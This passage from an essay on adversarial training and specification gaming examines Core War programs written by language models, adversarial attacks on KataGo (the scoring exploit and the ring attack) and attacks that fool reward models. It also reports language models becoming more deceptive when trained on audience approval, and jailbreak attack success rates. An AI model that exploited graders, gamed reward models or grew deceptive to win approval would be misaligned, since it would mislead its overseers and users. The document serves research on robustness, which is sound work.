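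Pagie and Paulien Hogeweg had earlier gotten different results on the same problem. Coevolution succeeded in nine of their 20 runs and random points in seven, so they attributed the success mostly to testing on a few points at a time. Williams traced the difference in coevolution's success rate to where the tests started. Pagie and Hogeweg had started them all at the same central point, while Williams scattered them. When Williams used their starting point, coevolution succeeded about as often as it had for them. But even with Pagie's help, Williams couldn't explain why random points did worse in the new experiment. Chance may be part of it, since 20 runs is few.

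According to *The role of speciation in spatial coevolutionary function approximation* (2007), researchers increasingly accepted that spatial arrangements such as the grid can dramatically improve coevolution on this kind of problem, but they did not yet fully understand why.

### One opponent or a series of them

*Digital Red Queen*, published in January 2026 by researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI, makes the comparison using programs written by language models. The programs play Core War, a game from 1984 in which they share one block of computer memory and try to make each other crash. A program can attack by writing an invalid instruction into the memory location its opponent is about to execute.

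A program's score depends on how long it survives and how many others survive with it. Each step is worth the same amount of credit, which the surviving programs split equally. If two programs fight and one crashes halfway through, the winner ends with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5.

GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the first programs and then suggested changes to them. The search sorted programs into many types by how much memory they used and how many processes they started in total during a battle, and kept the best program of each type.

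In the fixed version, the researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people, with 1,000 attempts at improvement per search. The resulting programs were specialists. On average, each beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs, but as a group they beat or tied 96.3%.

The second figure is weak evidence of how well any one program copes with unfamiliar opponents. It counts a human program if at least one evolved program beats or ties it, and for each human program, one of the evolved programs had trained against it. A player using the whole group would need to know the opponent in advance to choose the right program.

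The other version began with one of 96 human programs and continued for several rounds. Each round searched for a program that did well against the champions of earlier rounds. The researchers then tested each champion against 317 human programs. The share that it beat or tied, which they call its generality, rose on average over the rounds. One evolved program, chosen as an example of a strong result, beat or tied 84.5% of the 317.

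Generality rose whether new programs faced only the previous champion or a longer history of champions. The longer history mainly reduced intransitivity, which the researchers measured by counting every set of three champions in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. There were 77% fewer of these sets when each new program faced every earlier champion than when it faced only the last one. This agrees with other evidence that archives reduce cycling, but the measure counts cycles in who beats whom, and a search could avoid those cycles.

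These results don't prove that changing opponents work better than a fixed fitness function, for two reasons. First, the fixed version used a single opponent, which is about the weakest fixed test possible. The researchers had hundreds of human programs, so they could have selected against a varied panel of ten or twenty and kept the rest for the final test. Second, the version with changing opponents got more search. Each extra round is another search that starts with the champions of all the earlier rounds, so if the rounds are equally long, a champion from the tenth round has had ten times as much search as a program from the fixed version. A fairer test would give the fixed version ten rounds as well.

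In Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment, training against a changing opponent also worked better than training against a fixed one. But the experiment shares the first weakness, because each network in the fixed groups faced only one opponent.

### Did anyone count the exploits?

These experiments mostly measured generalisation, which is how well candidates handled tests or opponents they had not been selected on. None counted exploits, so they can't directly show whether an adversary increases specification gaming.

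A high score for generalisation doesn't rule out gaming. A Core War program that exploited a fault in the simulator might beat hundreds of human-written programs it hadn't been trained against, and so appear to generalise well. Language models did exploit unusual cases in the simulator, such as numbers that grew astronomically large, and the researchers had to modify it to handle them. They don't report how often this happened, or whether it was more common against one opponent or many.

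The closest thing to a count comes from Pagie and Mitchell's block-expanding rules, which scored well on the fixed version's rows without really working out which state was in the majority. These rules were the best strategy found in 98 of the 100 fixed runs, compared with 14 of the 100 coevolutionary ones. The evolving rows could expose the shortcut because the program always checked answers against the true majority and gave a row credit whenever a rule got it wrong. If the program had miscounted the cells and marked wrong answers as right, rows would have earned no credit for those errors.

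## Does an adversary remove loopholes or multiply them?

An adversary tends to remove a loophole when exposing the loophole helps it win. If both sides benefit from the loophole, competition doesn't remove it and can give each side more reason to use it. Go programs are a demanding test of this. Their scoring is mostly sound, but training against opponents still left them with a serious weakness, and defences against one attacker have usually failed against the next.

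### What adversarial Goodhart covers

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two kinds. Both involve a regulator, who selects whatever scores well on a measure, and an agent with a different goal.

In adversarial misalignment, the agent makes its own selection, knowing what the regulator will select for. Their model is

$$M_R = G_R + X \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

Here *M<sub>R</sub>* is the regulator's measure, *G<sub>R</sub>* is the regulator's true goal and *X* is the error between them. The agent's goal is *G<sub>A</sub>*, but it selects for *M<sub>A</sub>*. Suppose an employer hires the applicants with the highest test scores, and the recruiter who draws up the shortlist wants to place friends. If *G<sub>A</sub>* is +1 for a friend and −1 for a stranger, the recruiter shortlists friends whose scores overstate their ability and strangers whose scores understate it. The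 employer then hires by score and gets mostly friends, who are worse than their scores suggest.

In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent for raising a measure, and the agent raises it in a way the regulator overlooked. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Competitive coevolution fits the cobra effect better than it fits adversarial misalignment. The designer rewards candidates for wins, and a candidate can win in a way the designer overlooked, such as making its opponent run out of memory. Adversarial misalignment doesn't fit well because selection rewards an opponent for winning, not for spoiling the designer's measure, and an evolved opponent has no information about what the designer will select.

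*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the analysis to several interacting agents and lists five kinds of failure, two of which resemble problems in coevolution. In accidental steering, agents together unexpectedly push a system into a state where their measures stop working. Manheim's example is a pair of pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. In adversarial optimisation, an opponent seeks out the cases that its victim's model of the world handles badly, as when a chess program chooses the openings in which its rival is weakest.

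In the chess example, the victim is the other player. Mistaking those wins for all-round skill would also hurt the designer, but the exposed weakness could help the designer build a better player.

The 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where the trained model actively manipulates the measure. It describes its own models as too weak to do this and says its results might stop holding once models can.

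### The case for robustness

Suppose a candidate has a flaw that matters in one situation out of 10,000. A fixed set of 1,000 random tests has about a 10% chance of including such a situation, and even then the flaw will probably make the candidate fail only one test. But an opponent that discovers the flaw may be able to create that situation in every game. The candidate then loses every game, and selection strongly favours any mutant without the flaw.

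Theory offers some support for the view that an adversary removes loopholes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a zero-sum game. They also expect ordinary self-play to eliminate exploits that are easy to find.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) provides some practical evidence from language models. The researchers trained an attacker, which writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, together with a defender that learns to resist them. They then tested the defender against three attack methods not used in training. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, write prompts that people can read. PAIR's success rate fell from 45% against the original model to 7% against the trained defender, and TAP's fell from 49%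 to 10%. The success rate of the third method, GCG, fell from 62% to 25%. The training therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks, though it helped less against GCG, and it was mainly meant to resist readable prompts.

### Why a rival may not correct a flawed judge

An opponent has no reason to expose a flaw that it also profits from. To see why, suppose a judge gives each entry *x* a score equal to its true quality plus an error:

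$$J(x) = Q(x) + E(x)$$

Two players submit entries *a* and *b*. The first player's payoff is *J*(*a*) − *J*(*b*), and the second player's is the opposite. When the first player chooses *a*, the term *J*(*b*) is the same for every option, so it drops out of the choice:

$$\arg\max_a\,[J(a) - J(b)] = \arg\max_a J(a)$$

The same is true for the second player, so both look for whatever the judge scores highest, even when that score is wrong, just as a single player would. The table shows three made-up sales pitches.

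| Pitch | True quality | Judge's error | Judge's score | Payoff against an accurate pitch | Payoff against an invented pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| Exaggerated | 6 | 3 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| Invented | 3 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The invented pitch is the best choice whatever the rival does. Once both players use it, each has a payoff of zero, as they did when both were accurate, so the payoffs don't reflect the fall in quality from 8 to 3. A zero-sum payoff removed the incentive for testers and learners to settle for easy tests, but it doesn't help here, because each player can exploit the judge without the other's cooperation.

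Besides failing to correct the flaw, competition can make it more harmful, because a relative payoff has no "good enough" level. If customers accepted any pitch that scored at least 8, the accurate pitch would succeed and lying would gain nothing. In a contest, a pitch that scores 8 loses to any pitch that scores higher, so there can always be something to gain by lying to raise the score.

The same thing can happen when the judge's choice involves chance. Suppose the first player wins with probability

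$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(J(a) - J(b))}}$$

A small increase in *J*(*a*) then raises *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). Against a fixed rival, a player with a lead of 5 wins 99.3% of the time, and the rate is 0.007. If the rival keeps pace, *p* stays at one half and the rate at 0.25, nearly 40 times as high, so the player always has a reason to push the judge's score further.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the effect of optimising a judge's score depends critically on the tail of the judge's error distribution, meaning how often the judge makes very large errors. If the tail is long, optimising the score can harm the true goal.

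The argument applies only when a player can't change how the judge scores its rival. If the second player can prove to the judge that the first player's claim is false, *J*(*a*) also depends on *b*, and inventing a claim becomes risky. Under Sims's scoring rule, a creature could lower its rival's score by pushing it away from the cube, but it couldn't make the program deduct points because the rival had reached the cube by falling.

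### Winning at simulated sports without standing up

An earlier experiment tested whether players that had trained against each other were hard to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took simulated robots that had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, which is similar to using a hall of fame. They froze one robot and trained a new opponent to beat it, so the new opponent was optimising against a fixed target.

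In one game, a humanoid runner had to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The new blocker never stood up and instead fell to the ground in a contorted position. It won 86% of the games, while a normal blocker won 47%. The new blocker had trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner.

Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the runner's losses, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the contorted blocker, but did worse against the normal one. The contorted blocker had won by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way.

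Further training protected the victims against these particular attackers. But when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new opponent that beat the retrained victim, this time by physically interfering with it. They suggested that repeated retraining might protect against a range of attackers, and researchers later tested this idea in Go.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players place stones on a grid, capture groups by surrounding them, and try to control more territory. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, learned by playing against itself. It can search ahead before each move, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

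Wang and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could query its network for an evaluation of any position, but they had no access to the weights. In games they could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

One attacker exploited the scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and people normally remove hopelessly trapped stones before they count territory. The computer rules that KataGo used leave those stones on the board, so a few stray enemy stones can prevent a large area from counting. The attacker scattered stones in KataGo's territory and securely held a small corner. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed and won on points. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo.

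Wang and colleagues fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games.

Another attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a weakness in KataGo's play. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. A person would have seen the danger, but KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the repair.

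| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

The attacker plays Go badly. It beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form an intransitive cycle. Its almost perfect record against KataGo, one of the world's best players, was therefore weak evidence of general skill. Humans can use its method, though. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

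The two attacks exposed different problems. Stray stones won because of how the rules counted points, and one change to the program stopped them. The ring attack did not depend on a quirk in the rules. It exploited a danger that KataGo did not recognise. That blind spot gave neither player an advantage in self-play, but it survived training because both players had it and so could not exploit it.

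### Defences that lasted until the next attacker

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that a network released in May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94% of games even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

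Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences:

- Training on attack positions: KataGo's developers continued to add positions, until they made up a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games.
- Repeated rounds: the researchers trained a defender against an attacker, then a new attacker against that defender, and so on for nine rounds.
- A different network: they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

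New attackers beat all of them:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring attack by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
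| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. More search helped KataGo against some attacks. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the attacker's 65% win rate in the table fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

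The repeated rounds are the closest of the three to coevolution. The defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. With enough search, it typically learned to beat that attacker and could still beat the earlier ones. This was historical progress, and the results of games within the run would have looked encouraging.

To test for global progress, Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. It used less than 5% of the defender's training compute and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. Like the earlier attackers, it captured a ring of stones. The attacks differed in details such as the shape of the stones inside the ring. These details make little difference to a human defender, but what the program learned about one version did not reliably carry over to the next.

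The defence did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, this new attacker won only 4% of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the original KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

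The vision transformer was vulnerable too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. They reason that an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. Manheim warned in 2018 that self-play seemed particularly likely to reinforce a model's errors, because the feedback depends on the same faulty model. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying methods such as PSRO, which trains against a mixture of stored policies.

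*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe the result as more robust but still vulnerable to ring positions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, presents MADRID, a method that uses search instead of a trained attacker to look for situations an agent handles badly. If such searches work well in Go, they could reduce the computation needed to find new attacks to train on.

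The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training reduced successful attacks at the network's weakest point from 36,610 to 1,339. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. Adversarial training also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%.

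### Attacking the judge before using it

An adversary can also help repair a scoring rule. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is specification gaming of a learned fitness function. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, so accuracy on familiar inputs does little to guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

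Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker to find such answers in advance. An earlier proposal had relied on people to spot the judge's mistakes, which would be expensive, so they used a second reward model instead. If the target model scores an answer above a threshold, the attacker earns

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

where *R*<sub>1</sub> is the target's score, *R*<sub>2</sub> is the second model's score and *λ* is usually greater than 1. The attacker therefore looks for answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

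The attack worked more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of these models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 such answers to the training data, each paired with a normal answer marked as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer succeeded. Language models could then train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before they showed signs of gaming it.

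Disagreement between two reward models is only a proxy for low answer quality. In a test with a simulated true score, greater disagreement went with lower quality in the attacker's answers (a correlation of −0.70), but the two were almost uncorrelated in ordinary answers (−0.05).

The method also misses flaws that the two models share. Suppose *λ* is 2 and the target gives two bad answers a score of 2 each. If the second model gives one of them −1, the attacker earns 4 for it. If the second model gives the other a 2, the attacker earns −2. The attacker therefore learns to avoid errors that both models make. Shared errors are a particular concern in the simulated test because its two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data.

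It is encouraging that the attack stopped working after two rounds, but in Go, defenders that resisted known attackers still lost to newly trained ones. The longer training runs are stronger evidence because they trained the language models to find high rewards rather than repeat the original attack.

### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) seems to show competition directly increasing dishonesty in language models. El and Zou trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. One method then trained the model on the majority's choice, and the other also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

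The trained models usually won more than half of their contests against the originals. They also became less honest or more inflammatory in 18 of the 20 comparisons that El and Zou report, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one comparison, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the two exceptions, the other model's share fell.

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which overstates how closely the two were linked, because the figures come from different training methods. One method raised the win rate by 6.3 points and deception by 5.7%, while the other raised the win rate by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%. The 14.0% is also a relative change, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%.

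The main results compare the trained models only with the same models before training, so without a control group the study can't show that competition caused the changes. Both messages in each contest came from the same model, and the audience did not change. This setup is very close to the one in the shared-judge argument, where the rival's score drops out and training selects whatever the audience likes. The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the original product description, so they could not tell when a pitch invented a detail such as a silicone case, and the rival could not point it out to them.

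A suitable control would have the same audience rate messages one at a time, and train the model on those that score above a fixed threshold. If deception rose just as much, optimising for approval would be enough to explain it. If deception rose less, especially with a threshold that honest messages could easily reach, that would be evidence that competing against a rival increased it.

### Strategies that work on every test

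Adversaries help partly by making training more varied, which makes narrow tricks less useful. But variety may favour a more general kind of gaming. *Physics of RL*, an online post, hypothesises that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, where a model works out what will earn a high score instead of concentrating on the task.

A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn rewards in at most 1,000 attempts, or 100 if the attempts are spread over 100 environments. A strategy that works everywhere can earn rewards in all 10,000 attempts in either case. The post supports its hypothesis with a toy mathematical model in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

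Variety does not necessarily lead to gaming, because real skill can also work everywhere. The danger is greatest when every environment uses a grader with the same flaw, since a model can then learn one exploit and use it throughout training. Changing opponents would only eliminate tricks that depended on a particular opponent. *Digital Red Queen* reports that programs from separate runs became more alike as they learned to beat more opponents, which could result from either general skill or a shared loophole.

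The hypothesis rests on a toy model and concerns variety in general rather than competition. An experiment could test it by training models against different numbers of opponents with the same flawed grader, then counting how often the trained models exploited the grader.

### What decides the outcome

Whether an opponent removes loopholes or multiplies them depends largely on who controls the tests and who controls the marking. When an opponent chooses the tests but the designer marks them correctly, the opponent earns its reward by finding real errors. If players can influence the marking, they may have an easier way to win. In the extreme case, which Manheim calls goal co-option, an opponent controls a system that its victim runs on or relies on. More capable opponents would make this problem worse, so the designer has to prevent players from influencing the marking.

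It also matters whether the opponent shares the flaw. Self-play is easy to set up and keeps opponents at the right strength, but a copy of the player has the same blind spots. Opponents with different training or designs are more likely to expose a mistake, though the vision transformer shows that a new design alone may not be enough. When the flaw is in the judge, even very different opponents may all learn to exploit it, so the designer needs a different judge.

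Finally, the designer needs fresh tests from outside the run. In Go, this meant training a new attacker after the defence was complete and reporting how much compute the attack took. A failed attack doesn't prove that a defender is robust. During the nine rounds, three of the defenders seemed unusually hard for their own attackers to beat, but the ninth attacker beat every defender, even when the defenders used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those three were probably no more robust than the final defender, and that their original attackers had got stuck during training.
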